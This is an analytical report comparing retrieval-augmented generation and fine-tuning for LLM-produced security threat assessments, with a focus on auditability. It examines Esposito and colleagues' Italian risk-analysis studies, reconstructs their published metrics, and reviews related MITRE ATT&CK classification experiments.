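# Retrieval-augmented generation or fine-tuning for threat assessments: which can be audited?

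## How do retrieval and fine-tuning each produce a threat assessment?

A threat assessment is a judgement that a particular system faces certain threats because it has certain weaknesses, usually with a rating of their seriousness and a list of countermeasures. Security teams usually start from a knowledge base, which is a fixed, written collection of threats, vulnerabilities or attack methods, and decide which entries apply to the system under review. Researchers have begun to use large language models, programs that write text by predicting it one piece at a time, to make that decision.

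A model can apply an organisation's knowledge base in two ways. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component called the retriever selects entries that look relevant and adds them to the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. With fine-tuning, the organisation trains the model further on past assessments, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Both methods can produce the same assessment, but they leave different evidence, and in safety-critical work someone has to review that evidence before the organisation acts.

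*Beyond Words* (Esposito, Palagiano and colleagues, 2024) includes a two-sentence case from the files of an Italian company that works in civil and military security. An in-house team of expert programmers built a secure log-in application with single sign-on (one log-in that opens several services), and nobody tested it before release. The security company's experts found two risks. One was threat M4, "asynchronous attack", through vulnerability V7, "untested software applications". The other was threat M1, "queuing access", through vulnerability V8, "inadequate logical access control".

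The two-sentence description is a scenario, Esposito and colleagues' term for an excerpt from a risk-analysis interview. They take their other definitions from Italy's National Security Authority. A threat is the possibility that someone, by accident or on purpose, compromises a system's security. On their account, it exists whether or not anyone ever acts on it. A vulnerability is a weakness or a missing control that makes a compromise easier. So the experts judged that V7 had made a standing threat, M4, more likely to succeed, but they did not predict an attack on the log-in application.

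The codes come from the Italian Authority's 1995 security standard for military computer systems. The standard is not freely available, and Esposito and colleagues infer that it is absent from the models' training data. An ordinary language model may well identify untested software as dangerous, but it has no basis for classifying it under the standard's code, V7. RAG and fine-tuning are two ways of supplying the missing information.

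The secrecy also prevents outsiders from looking up what an "asynchronous attack" is. *The TOCTTOU attack* (2021), a personal blog post and so a weak authority, uses the term for an attack on the gap between checking something and using it. MITRE's *CAPEC-29*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack patterns, describes an attack of that type, in which the adversary changes a file after a program first accesses it but before the program uses it. In a log-in system, the target might be a session token that is valid when checked but has changed by the time the system relies on it. That reading fits the example, since testing might catch timing faults, but only a reader with a copy of the standard can confirm it.

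MITRE ATT&CK, by contrast, is a public knowledge base. MITRE, an American non-profit, started it in 2013 to document how intruders behave in Windows networks. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes its layers. A tactic is the attacker's goal, such as access to credentials. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, such as dumping stored credentials from a machine, and a sub-technique is a narrower version, such as dumping them from a particular Windows store. Procedures are the specific ways attackers have carried out techniques or sub-techniques. Version 20, released on 13 October 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise systems, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Because ATT&CK is public, a model has probably seen much of it in training and can name a technique without having the entry in its prompt. This is convenient but makes it harder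 to tell where an answer came from.

A pair of codes is also only the start of a full assessment. In the Italian process, analysts next assign a vulnerability value, choose countermeasures, compute the value that remains, and check an index called P. If P is 30 or less, they have to find more countermeasures. Car makers follow a different standard, ISO/SAE 21434, summarised in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026). Under this standard, analysts rate the feasibility of each attack path on four levels and combine it with the impact into a risk value from 1 to 5. A reviewer may want to check the judgement made at each of these steps. The pairing of M4 with V7 is simple enough to follow through both methods.

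### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning begins with old cases. Esposito and colleagues used OpenAI's format, in which each training example has three parts. A system message gives the standing instructions to identify the threats, link them to the national standard, reply in a fixed layout, and ask for more information if the scenario is too thin. A user message contains the scenario, and an assistant message contains the answer the experts agreed on. That answer can be detailed or as short as one word. In an earlier study, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Preliminary Security Risk Analysis*, Esposito and Palagiano (2024) trained a model to answer only "yes", "no" or "more", where "more" meant that the scenario lacked detail.

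Take an invented past case: a badge-reader program went live without a trial, and the experts answered M4 through V7. During training the model receives the scenario, and the software measures how probable the model finds the experts' answer. It does this token by token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. For a scenario $x$ and an expert answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

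where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the answer before token $t$. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) gives the short derivation. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) writes the same quantity summed over every example in the training set. The sum usually covers only the answer. *Aegis* (2025), for instance, masks out the tokens of the prompt, so the model pays no penalty for failing to predict the scenario itself.

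Suppose the model at first gives "V7" a probability of 0.05 at the point where the experts wrote it. If "V7" is a single token, it adds $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$ to the loss. For each weight it may adjust, the training software calculates which direction would reduce the loss and moves the weight a small step that way. After many steps over many examples, the probability might rise to 0.90, and the same token would add only about 0.1. Some services adjust only a small subset of the parameters to save time and money. Microsoft does this with low-rank adaptation.

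The fine-tuned model receives the instructions and the single sign-on scenario as a new case, then generates its answer, M4 and V7, one token at a time. No part of the system looks up the standard during this process. The model produces these codes because training made similar codes probable after similar descriptions.

The loss falls whenever the experts' answer becomes more probable, whatever the reason. Suppose that most of the training scenarios with the answer V7 also mentioned an in-house team. The model could then learn to associate "in-house" with V7, and the loss would fall just as if it had learned to recognize the missing tests. The single sign-on scenario contains both cues, so a reviewer could not tell from a right answer which one produced it. Esposito and colleagues chose varied scenarios so that the model would not anchor on particular keywords. Variety makes such a shortcut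 less likely, but it does not let a reviewer check whether the model took one in a particular case.

### Retrieval

RAG does not change the model's weights. The software first splits the knowledge base into passages. According to OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide, the company's service by default cuts each file into chunks of 800 tokens, and each chunk shares 400 tokens with the next. The overlap keeps a sentence near a boundary from losing its context. These defaults are a poor fit for a table of short entries, because a single chunk could hold a dozen threats and a citation to the chunk would not identify a specific one. An organisation that wants to cite V7 by itself should store it as its own passage.

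An embedding model, a separate and usually smaller network, then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings end up pointing in similar directions. When the single sign-on scenario comes in, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too. The retriever compares the two by cosine similarity, which Dai, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Attack Investigation Approach Leveraging Threat-Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Models*, write as

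$$\mathrm{sim}(e(Q), e(d_i)) = \frac{e(Q) \cdot e(d_i)}{\lVert e(Q) \rVert \, \lVert e(d_i) \rVert}$$

Here $Q$ is the query, $d_i$ is the $i$-th passage and $e$ is the embedding. The numerator multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by their lengths gives a score that depends only on the angle between them, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

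OpenAI illustrates how semantic search differs from keyword search with the question of when people went to the moon. A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 shares no keywords with the question but has a semantic similarity of 65%. A sentence about eating a moon cake has a 40% keyword overlap with the question but a semantic similarity of only 28%.

For the single sign-on scenario, the three highest-scoring entries might look like this. The scores are invented.

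| Entry | Invented similarity to the scenario |
|---|---|
| V7, untested software applications | 0.62 |
| V8, inadequate logical access control | 0.55 |
| M4, asynchronous attack | 0.31 |

The retriever passes on the top $k$ entries. With $k = 3$, all of these reach the model. With $k = 2$, M4 drops out, and the model would have to omit the threat or guess at a code it has never seen. The low score for M4 is invented but plausible, because the scenario mentions a log-in and a lack of testing but not timing. An expert connects these to timing by knowing how software fails, which similarity of wording may not capture. Dai and colleagues note that RAG's effectiveness depends directly on retrieval quality. Designers can raise $k$ for safety. For example, the file-search tool that OpenAI built for its assistants adds up to 20 chunks to the prompt by default. However, a higher $k$ makes the prompt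 longer and brings in more irrelevant entries.

Next, the software assembles the prompt. It might contain an instruction to assess the scenario using the supplied entries and cite one for each finding, then the text of V7, V8 and M4, then the scenario. The model outputs a finding that the application faces M4 through V7 and cites both entries. Dai and colleagues write such an answer as $\mathrm{LLM}(Q, \{d_1, \ldots, d_k\})$, a function of both the query and the retrieved passages.

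The assessment also depends on the model's weights, which the notation hides. The model still predicts one token at a time, and the retrieved entries only shift the probabilities. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026), a paper on tax documents, notes that standard RAG systems often treat retrieved passages as "soft context" and may not show which source supports which claim. Many of them also answer when the search finds nothing useful. In the example, a model could receive all three entries, ignore them, and write something plausible about log-in security from its general training.

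### Scoring the answers

To measure how often either method gets it right, researchers compare the model's findings with the ground truth, the answers that experts agreed on. A finding that matches is a true positive (TP). A reported threat that is not real is a false positive (FP), and a real one that the model missed is a false negative (FN). Three figures follow:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

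Precision is the share of reported threats that are real. Recall is the share of real threats that the model reported. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two.

For the single sign-on application, the ground truth has two pairs, M4 with V7 and M1 with V8. A model that reports the first pair, misses the second and adds two pairs that the experts reject would have a precision of 1/3, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.40. A model that reports forty pairs, including the two real ones, would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.05. Its F1 would be about 0.10, much lower than the plain average of precision and recall, which is about 0.53.

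F1 gives false positives and false negatives equal weight, but most security people do not. Esposito and Palagiano consider a missed threat worse than a false alarm. A false alarm may lead the company to add an unnecessary countermeasure, while a missed threat leaves the system open to attack. The scores also depend on what counts as one finding. If a model reports threat M4 through vulnerability V8, and only the threat is correct, it earns full credit, half or none depending on the rule the evaluators choose. The ground truth can also change. In *Beyond Words*, the reviewers could add a finding to it when they agreed that a model or a human had spotted a real risk missing from the original analysis.

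All these figures describe a batch of assessments. A model with an F1 of 0.9 is still wrong about some systems, and a reviewer cannot tell from the score whether the single sign-on application is one of them. The reviewer needs the file on that application's assessment to check.

### What stays on file

| | RAG | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to this judgement | Scenario, search query, retrieved entries, scores, assembled prompt, answer with citations | Scenario, prompt, answer |
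| Common to all judgements by the same system | Model version, knowledge base version, retriever settings | Base model, fine-tuned model version, training set, training settings |

The training record can be thorough. The sample job in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide lists the base model, the training file, the number of passes over the data, the size of the training steps, the random seed and the identifier of the finished model. A reviewer could use it to establish which model gave the answer. But the record is the same for the single sign-on application as for every other system the model assesses. Only the training examples that mention M4 or V7 bear on them in particular, and nothing on file shows which of those examples affected the answer.

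RAG can leave a much better record of a single judgement, depending on the settings. The sample response in OpenAI's *File search* guide contains a search query, an answer and four citations, all to the same PDF by file name, but the field for search results is empty. OpenAI notes that the tool returns those results only if the developer asks for them. An organisation that kept only the default response would know that M4 came from "the standard", but would have no copy of the passages the model received.

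The log itself can cause two smaller problems. First, the tool may rewrite the query before it searches. In the sample response, the user asked "What is deep research by OpenAI?" and the tool searched for "What is deep research?". If a scenario has several details, a rewrite could lose one that matters, such as the missing tests, so the log should include the rewritten query too. Second, a logged score may not be a cosine similarity. According to OpenAI's *Using file search tool in the Responses API*, the ranker uses hybrid search, which combines similarity of meaning with keyword matches. A reviewer who recomputes the cosine similarity may therefore get a different number even if nothing went wrong.

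### The four parts of auditability

A judgement is auditable if someone who did not produce it can check it. Four properties make this possible, and a judgement can have one of them without having the next.

Provenance is a record of the source that the system names for each statement. The RAG answer has it, since it cites V7 and M4. The fine-tuned model's answer has some provenance, and so is not wholly opaque, because a reviewer can look up V7 in the standard. But the reviewer can find no sign that the entry played a part in the answer, because the model produced the code from its weights with no entry in the prompt. Each claim also needs its own provenance. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) gives an example in which a research agent draws three claims from four sources and only one of the claims is valid, which yields a coverage score of 0.33. A threat assessment with a reference at the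 foot of the page could score as low.

Support means that the cited source, read by itself, is enough to back up the statement. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) notes that retrieval does not establish support, because a system can fetch relevant passages and still attach citations that do not entail the claim. Suppose the entry for V7 reads, in invented wording, "software put into operation without documented tests". Together with the scenario, this entry supports the finding that V7 applies. If the model cites only V7 for the whole statement "M4 through V7", the answer passes on provenance but fails on support, because the entry does not mention asynchronous attacks.

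Citing M4 as well gives only limited support. That entry presumably defines the attack, but perhaps neither entry states that a lack of testing enables this attack in particular, as the assessment claims. If the standard has no table linking vulnerabilities to threats, the link rests on expert judgement, and the published example gives no reason for the pairing. The experts' own answer, which researchers use to score the models, might therefore fail a strict test of support. A reviewer should expect the entries to define the codes, but should look elsewhere for the argument that they apply.

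A citation or stated reason is faithful only if it really determined the model's judgement. The model might have rated the software as risky because of the words "no testing procedures" and its general training, and then picked V7 from the prompt as a suitable label. The citation would still be accurate. *ProvenAI* (2026) notes that a citation list shows which documents the model reports using, but not whether removing one would have changed the response. It proposes removing the documents one at a time and running the question again. If the reviewer deletes V7 from the prompt and the model still reports untested software as the weakness, under some other code, then V7 supplied only the label for the finding. This matters a good deal if the organisation has to show that it applied the standard.

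Reproducibility means that the same input, model and knowledge base always give the same judgement. It is largely independent of the other three. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so a RAG system could report M4 through V7 today, with an apt citation that did guide the answer, and only M1 through V8 tomorrow. A fine-tuned model, by contrast, could answer V7 every time the input contains the words "in-house", which would be perfectly reproducible even if the model gave the wrong reason for its answer.

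Reproducibility also requires that the model still exists. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1, along with the models customers fine-tuned from it, on 14 January 2027. The company will stop accepting new self-serve fine-tuning jobs on 6 January, so customers will not be able to train a replacement there. An organisation that keeps its own copy of an open model avoids the problem. After the shutdown, assessments made with GPT-4.1 cannot be rerun, whether they used RAG or fine-tuning. But if the organisation stored the retrieved entries, a reviewer can still read V7 and M4 and decide whether they support the finding.

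## What did the direct test on mission-critical risk analysis find?

The Italian company behind the single sign-on example supplied the data for two 2024 studies. The first was a pilot that tested only fine-tuning. The second, *Beyond Words*, compared RAG with fine-tuning on the same scenarios and the same national standard.

### The pilot

Esposito and Palagiano tested whether a model could tell if a scenario contained any security risk at all, so they limited its answers to "yes", "no" or "more". The company's risk team supplied 200 samples from finished analyses, and the researchers discarded 59, mostly because they were sensitive or unrepresentative. Of the remaining 141, they used 70 to fine-tune GPT-3.5, 30 to check its progress during training (validation), and 41 to test the fine-tuned model, the original GPT-3.5 and seven human experts.

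The fine-tuned model made four errors, for an accuracy of 0.90, while the original model made 19, for an accuracy of 0.525. Six of the seven experts scored between 0.60 and 0.80. The seventh, a security director with 45 years of experience, made no errors. The fine-tuned model took 18 seconds, and the experts took 7 to 15 minutes.

The gain over the original model is large enough to take seriously, even in such a small test. The win over six of the seven experts is less impressive. Esposito and Palagiano report 40 test samples in one place and 41 in another, and the accuracies fit 40. Out of 40, the model got 36 right and three of the experts got 32, a margin of four samples. Three of the seven experts had a background in logistics. One expert's figures also conflict, since an accuracy of 0.60 means 16 errors out of 40 but the results list nine. The pilot did not require anyone to name a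 threat or a vulnerability, so it could not show whether fine-tuning teaches a model to apply the standard.

### Five models on the same standard

For *Beyond Words*, Esposito and colleagues drew 193 scenarios from more than 50 analyses that the company had archived over five years. These yielded 1,283 samples, each consisting of a scenario and the description of its associated risk, if any. The fine-tuning data came from 135 scenarios, with 648 samples for training and 278 for validation. The other 58 scenarios, with 357 samples, formed the test set. The fine-tuned model was therefore tested on scenarios absent from its fine-tuning data, but they came from the same company.

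The researchers tested the standard GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both models with RAG, and a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning for GPT-4 was not yet generally available, so they could compare all three versions only for GPT-3.5, and the study cannot show how fine-tuning would have affected GPT-4. Both models are now several generations old.

Human experts analysed the same test samples, and three other experts reviewed the answers of both the models and the humans. It is unclear how many experts were in the first group, because the abstract mentions two, the description of the set-up mentions three, and the account of the analysis mentions four. Two is the most likely number, since the table of working times and the public record of the study's data, the *Replication Package for "Beyond Words"* (2024), both list two.

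| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Actionable | Extended the ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.484 | 0.456 | 0.929 | 83% | 9% |
| GPT-3.5 with RAG | 0.468 | 0.468 | 1.000 | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 0.828 | 0.827 | 0.984 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 0.651 | 0.571 | 0.857 | 92% | 26% |
| GPT-4 with RAG | 0.553 | 0.485 | 0.917 | 85% | 37% |
| Human experts (average) | 0.856 | 0.892 | 0.891 | 0% | 0% |

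Accuracy is the share of all cases that a model or expert got right, including the harmless ones. An analysis is actionable if it lets a human reader understand the threat and do something about it. It extends the ground truth if it includes a vulnerability that the original analysis lacked and the reviewer accepts. The reviewers also judged whether each analysis was comprehensive, meaning that it captured the scenario's risks. Each model scored the same for comprehensiveness as for actionability. The human experts scored 53% for comprehensiveness.

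Esposito and colleagues favor fine-tuning for accuracy, RAG for finding hidden risks and avoiding invented ones, and the plain models for actionable advice. They also found that the human experts were more accurate overall than the models.

RAG did not improve accuracy in this test. GPT-3.5's accuracy stayed about the same and GPT-4's fell from 0.65 to 0.55, while recall rose for both. The models reported risks more readily when the standard was in the prompt, possibly because a prompt full of threat descriptions makes a model more likely to find one that fits.

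The models were much faster than the people. The two experts with recorded times took 211 and 148 minutes, while the five models took between 1 and 21 minutes, or 13.6 on average. Esposito and colleagues calculate a saving of up to 92%, but this leaves out the reviewers, who took about 39 minutes on average. Adding one review to both the experts' and the models' times lowers the saving to about 76%. If those 39 minutes covered one full set of answers to the 58 scenarios, as the experts' three hours suggest, a reviewer spent about 40 seconds on each. In that time, a reviewer could judge whether a finding sounds right, but could hardly look up the entry in the standard and compare it with the scenario.

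### The cases behind the percentages

The fine-tuned model had an accuracy of 0.83, compared with 0.65 for GPT-4. Whether the fine-tuned model is better depends on which cases each model faced. Esposito and colleagues do not give the underlying counts, so this report reconstructs them below from the published rates.

Let $p$ be precision, $r$ recall and $a$ accuracy. Then the definitions give

$$FP = TP\,\frac{1-p}{p}, \qquad FN = TP\,\frac{1-r}{r}, \qquad TN = \frac{a\,(TP+FP+FN)-TP}{1-a}$$

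where $TN$ is the number of true negatives, the harmless cases that the model correctly cleared. These equations fix the four counts relative to one another, and the last step is to find the smallest whole numbers that fit.

For plain GPT-4, the precision of 0.571429 is 4/7, or three false alarms for every four correct warnings. The recall of 0.857143 is 6/7, or one missed risk for every six found. The smallest number of true positives that fits both is 12, with 9 false positives and 2 false negatives. The third equation then gives 8.5 true negatives. Counts must be whole numbers, so all four have to be doubled, giving 24 true positives, 18 false positives, 4 false negatives and 17 true negatives. The same method gives the other rows below. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that a model identified as harmless, and balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity.

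| | TP | FP | FN | TN | Total | Share with a real risk | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 26 | 31 | 2 | 5 | 64 | 44% | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 with RAG | 73 | 83 | 0 | 0 | 156 | 47% | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 302 | 63 | 5 | 25 | 395 | 78% | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4 | 24 | 18 | 4 | 17 | 63 | 44% | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 with RAG | 33 | 35 | 3 | 14 | 85 | 42% | 0.29 | 0.60 |

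These counts reproduce all the published rates, including F1, to six decimal places. The true counts could be a multiple of these, such as twice as many in every cell, but the shares and the balanced accuracy would be the same. The reconstruction assumes that the accuracy formula printed in the paper contains a misprint, with false negatives where true negatives belong. It must be a misprint, because GPT-4's published rates would otherwise imply a negative number of true negatives. The human experts' counts can't be reconstructed in the same way, because their published figures are averages over several people.

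The replication package could settle the matter, since it contains the models' responses and the reviewers' verdicts as Excel files. Its description on Zenodo, a public archive for research data, doesn't give counts of right and wrong answers, so for now the reconstruction relies only on the published rates. The description also mentions 141 scenarios, while the paper has 193. The pilot's record, *Replication Package for "Leveraging Large Language Models for Preliminary Security Risk Analysis"* (2024), contains the same phrase, "all 141 scenarios collected". Most likely, someone copied the text and forgot to update it.

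GPT-3.5 with RAG never labelled a scenario as risk-free. This holds whatever the exact counts were. Its recall is 1, so it missed no risks, and its accuracy equals its precision, which can only happen if there were no true negatives. Its perfect recall therefore means very little, because a program that printed "risk" every time would have scored the same.

The researchers also either tested the models on different cases or counted the cases differently. The totals range from 63 to 395, and none of them equals 357, the stated size of the test set, or divides evenly into it. The totals for the two plain models are close to 58, the number of test scenarios, while the fine-tuned model's total is closer to the number of samples. The researchers may have scored some models once per scenario and the fine-tuned one once per sample, but this is a guess.

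The fine-tuned model's cases were much easier to score well on because about 78% of them contained a real risk, compared with 42% to 47% for the other models. The fine-tuned model's accuracy was 0.83, while a program that always prints "risk" would have an accuracy of 0.78 on the same cases. If the fine-tuned model kept the same recall and specificity on GPT-4's mix of cases, its accuracy would fall to about 0.60 and its precision to about 0.52, both lower than plain GPT-4's.

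Balanced accuracy corrects for the mix of risky and harmless cases by giving the two groups equal weight, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5. Plain GPT-4 scores 0.67, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 scores 0.63 and GPT-4 with RAG scores 0.60, but these gaps are too small to rank the three. If the smallest counts are the real ones, the difference of 0.04 between the first two has a standard error of about 0.06. Among the three versions of GPT-3.5, fine-tuning seems to have helped, with a score of 0.63 against 0.53 for the plain model and 0.50 for RAG. That gain is modest, and far smaller than the jump from 0.48 to 0.83 in the published accuracy.

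All five models also raised too many false alarms. Even plain GPT-4 cleared only about half of the harmless cases, and the fine-tuned model cleared 28%. If a tool flags nearly everything, human reviewers still have to sort the cases themselves, even on a team that prefers false alarms to missed threats.

### Did the models name the right entries?

None of these scores measures whether a model picked the correct code. Esposito and colleagues defined a false positive as reporting a threat or vulnerability in a scenario that has no risk, and a false negative as reporting none in a scenario that has a risk. They had no category for when a model correctly identifies a risk in the untested log-in application but assigns it V8 instead of the correct V7.

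Esposito and colleagues count an analysis as hallucinated if it names a threat or vulnerability that is not in the national tables, or uses one entry in place of another. They report that the models with RAG hallucinated least. When describing vulnerabilities, these models hallucinated slightly less often on average than the human experts, who did so in about half of the scenarios. The paper shows the distributions in a chart but gives no exact rates for the models.

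The experts' accuracy of 0.86 is odd if they used a wrong or non-existent entry about half the time, because many of those analyses must then have counted as accurate. The accuracy score therefore appears to measure mostly whether someone noticed a risk, while the hallucination score measures whether they applied the standard properly.

The second result is more relevant to an organisation that must follow a fixed knowledge base, and it favours RAG. It is the study's best evidence for RAG, but the paper gives no figures to show how large the advantage was.

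### The hidden risks

GPT-3.5 with RAG extended the ground truth in 67% of cases, by far the highest share. All the percentages for actionability and extension correspond to whole numbers out of 174, which is 58 scenarios times three reviewers, so the 67% is 116 of 174 individual verdicts. Two reviewers agreed strongly with each other, and the third agreed with them only moderately.

A model that reports a risk in every scenario gives the reviewers more candidates to accept. Judging how useful its suggestions were also requires the number the reviewers rejected, which the published tables omit. Forty good suggestions would be valuable if the model made fifty in total, but if it made four hundred, the reviewers would spend most of their time on bad ones.

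If the reviewers were right to accept so many new risks, the original analyses were incomplete, and some of the 83 "false positives" in the reconstruction may have been real risks. In that case, the model's precision was higher than measured.

Incomplete analyses are a bigger problem for fine-tuning because they are also the training data, so the model learns to reproduce them. The 0% results for both the fine-tuned model and the human experts are consistent with this. A model fine-tuned on an organisation's archive is likely to have the same gaps.

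### Actionability as a stand-in for explainability

Esposito and colleagues did not set out to test auditability, but their proposed measure of explainability bears on it. They use a definition from earlier work, under which an explainable AI system must give its audience (here, the experts who write and review risk analyses) details or reasons that make its functioning clear. They propose measuring this by actionability, arguing that an actionable output makes clear how the model works without further explanation.

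Actionability is not a good substitute, because advice can be clear and practical without revealing where it came from. "Test the log-in application before release" would be actionable whether the model got it from the entry for V7, from general training or from a lucky guess. A reviewer who relied on this measure would also prefer the models that could not cite the standard to the ones that could. Plain GPT-4 had the highest actionability, at 92%, without access to the standard. Giving it the standard lowered its score to 85%, and GPT-3.5's score fell from 83% to 67%.

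The zeros are just as hard to interpret. The reviewers judged that neither the fine-tuned model nor the human experts produced a single actionable analysis. It is hard to believe that professional risk analysts never wrote anything a reader could act on, and a simpler explanation is that both gave short answers. The published example of an expert answer consists of one sentence on the weakness, the codes for the threat and the vulnerability, and the label "Real", with no countermeasure or reason. The model probably imitated answers of this kind, since Esposito and colleagues trained it to do so in a fixed layout.

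If so, the 0% reflects the training examples and is weak evidence about fine-tuning as a method. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning the same model on answers that include countermeasures and reasons, then asking the reviewers again. That model would probably score much higher, but its judgement would be no easier to trace.

The statistics are also doubtful. Esposito and colleagues report no statistically significant difference between the models in actionability, but the reconstructed verdicts are 0 of 174 for one model and 160 of 174 for another. That difference would be significant in any sensible test on individual verdicts. They may have tested only a few summary figures per model, which would leave almost no power to detect a difference.

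They also claim, more specifically, that with RAG a reader can trace the threats and vulnerabilities back to the law. Their evidence is that responses from OpenAI's programming interface contain annotations linking parts of an answer to a document. They write that this guarantees traceability.

The annotations provide provenance, but Esposito and colleagues assumed this traceability feature of the software would work and report no measurement of it. They do not give the share of findings that carried an annotation, or say whether the annotations pointed to the right entry or only to the file. Other researchers have directly measured whether such citations generally support the claims attached to them.

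### Later studies

No one seems to have published a replication of the comparison. Esposito's doctoral thesis, *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025), includes the pilot but no new test of RAG against fine-tuning. The team's next paper, *On Large Language Models in Mission-Critical IT Governance* (Esposito, Palagiano and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 31 practitioners, mostly in European public administration and defence. It states that the team's earlier findings showed language models could outperform human experts in "speed and accuracy". That is true of the pilot, except for one expert, but *Beyond Words* found the humans more accurate.

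The survey's respondents had only privately hosted models in mind, because their data is not allowed to leave a given country or, in some cases, a given office. The 2024 tests used OpenAI's hosted models, so an organisation with these restrictions would need to repeat the comparison on a model it can run itself.

*A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) simplifies the results of this study, crediting RAG with low hallucination rates and improved actionability. The claim about hallucination is correct, but RAG improved actionability only in comparison with the human experts and the fine-tuned model. Adding RAG to the plain models made both less actionable. None of the studies covered in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the neighbouring field of security operations, compares RAG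 and fine-tuning on the same task.

Newer models may err in the opposite direction. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) asked 50 professionals and five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to rate the risk in 18 scenarios from 0 to 10. The models averaged 1.94 and the humans 3.60, although the two groups largely agreed on which scenarios were riskier (correlation 0.81).

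Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk. This is slightly too strong, because the study's only ground truth is the humans' own ratings, which varied widely. The task was also different, rating risks rather than deciding whether they exist, and the study involved neither RAG nor fine-tuning. Still, an organisation should not assume that a current model will warn too often, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to. If it misses risks instead, the reviewer's job is harder, because a missed risk leaves no finding to check.

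The closest later study of RAG is a Swedish paper, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (2025). Gültekin, Lilja and colleagues built a tool for autonomous forestry machines around Llama 2 7B, a small open model that runs locally. The tool retrieved material from 33 documents, including a past risk assessment from the railway sector and data from MITRE ATT&CK. The team chose RAG over fine-tuning partly because it was cheaper and would let them trace the information behind an answer.

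Twelve safety and security experts tried the tool and judged a complete risk assessment it had generated. None of them found the document trustworthy. Eight thought parts of it were inaccurate, and the risk levels often seemed arbitrary, with the rationale missing or impossible to follow. Even so, ten of the twelve would use the tool in their work, and nine saw value in having it criticise an assessment written by a person.

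The study had no fine-tuned or plain model for comparison, and Llama 2 was already old, so these complaints cannot be blamed on RAG in particular. They do suggest that access to sources was not enough for the experts, who wanted to know how the model had defined each element and arrived at each number. Gültekin and colleagues propose that a future version log the passages behind each output, so that an expert can check them before the next step begins.

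## Which approach is more accurate on other security tasks?

The Italian test didn't settle which approach is more accurate, partly because its models seem to have been tested on different cases. Other researchers have tested models on a related task, matching a description of an attack to entries in MITRE ATT&CK. As in a threat assessment, the model has to choose from a fixed list, but the attack has already happened, so the model doesn't have to determine whether a system is vulnerable.

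In these tests, retrieval helps a lot when it finds the right entry but can reduce accuracy when it doesn't. Fine-tuning helps most on tasks that closely match the training examples. No test cleanly compares the two methods on the same model. All the tests started from models released in 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably score higher.

### Looking up the tactic

Fayyazi, Taghdimi and Yang (2024), in *Advancing TTP Analysis*, asked models to name the attackers' tactics, or goals, in 9,532 short attack descriptions from ATT&CK. Each description could have more than one of 14 tactics. In one example, a group hijacked the order in which Windows searches for software libraries so that its own code would run. ATT&CK lists the tactics as privilege escalation, defence evasion and persistence, but Fayyazi and colleagues note that some analysts might prefer execution, so the ground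 truth is open to argument.

The fine-tuned model was SecureBERT, a small model already trained on security text. It classifies text and doesn't write answers. It gave each tactic a probability, and any tactic above 0.5 counted as a finding. It was fine-tuned on 639 ATT&CK descriptions of tactics, techniques and sub-techniques.

The retrieval setup used GPT-3.5. The software found the three attack descriptions most similar to the one in question, opened the ATT&CK pages they came from, and added the most relevant passages to the prompt. In a separate run, the software used only the page that contained the attack in question.

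| Model | Help it received | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBERT | Fine-tuning on 639 descriptions | 0.54 |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 | Pages for three similar attacks | 0.68 |
| GPT-3.5 | The exact page for the attack | 0.95 |

The last two scores differ so much because the exact page names the tactic, so the model only had to find it in the text. An analyst with a new case doesn't have that page, since choosing the right entry is most of the work. The 0.95 is therefore an upper limit that a real system could approach only if its retriever almost never failed.

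The 0.68 is an average of two very different results. In 4,115 cases, at least one of the three retrieved pages was the right one, and F1 was 0.88. In the other 5,417 cases, all three pages were wrong, and F1 was 0.52, which is worse than the 0.60 that GPT-3.5 scored with no retrieval.

Fayyazi and colleagues conclude that the wrong pages distracted the model. This is plausible, but GPT-3.5's score of 0.60 without retrieval covers all 9,532 cases, and the 5,417 cases where retrieval failed may have been harder to begin with. To separate the two explanations, they would need GPT-3.5's score without retrieval on those 5,417 cases alone.

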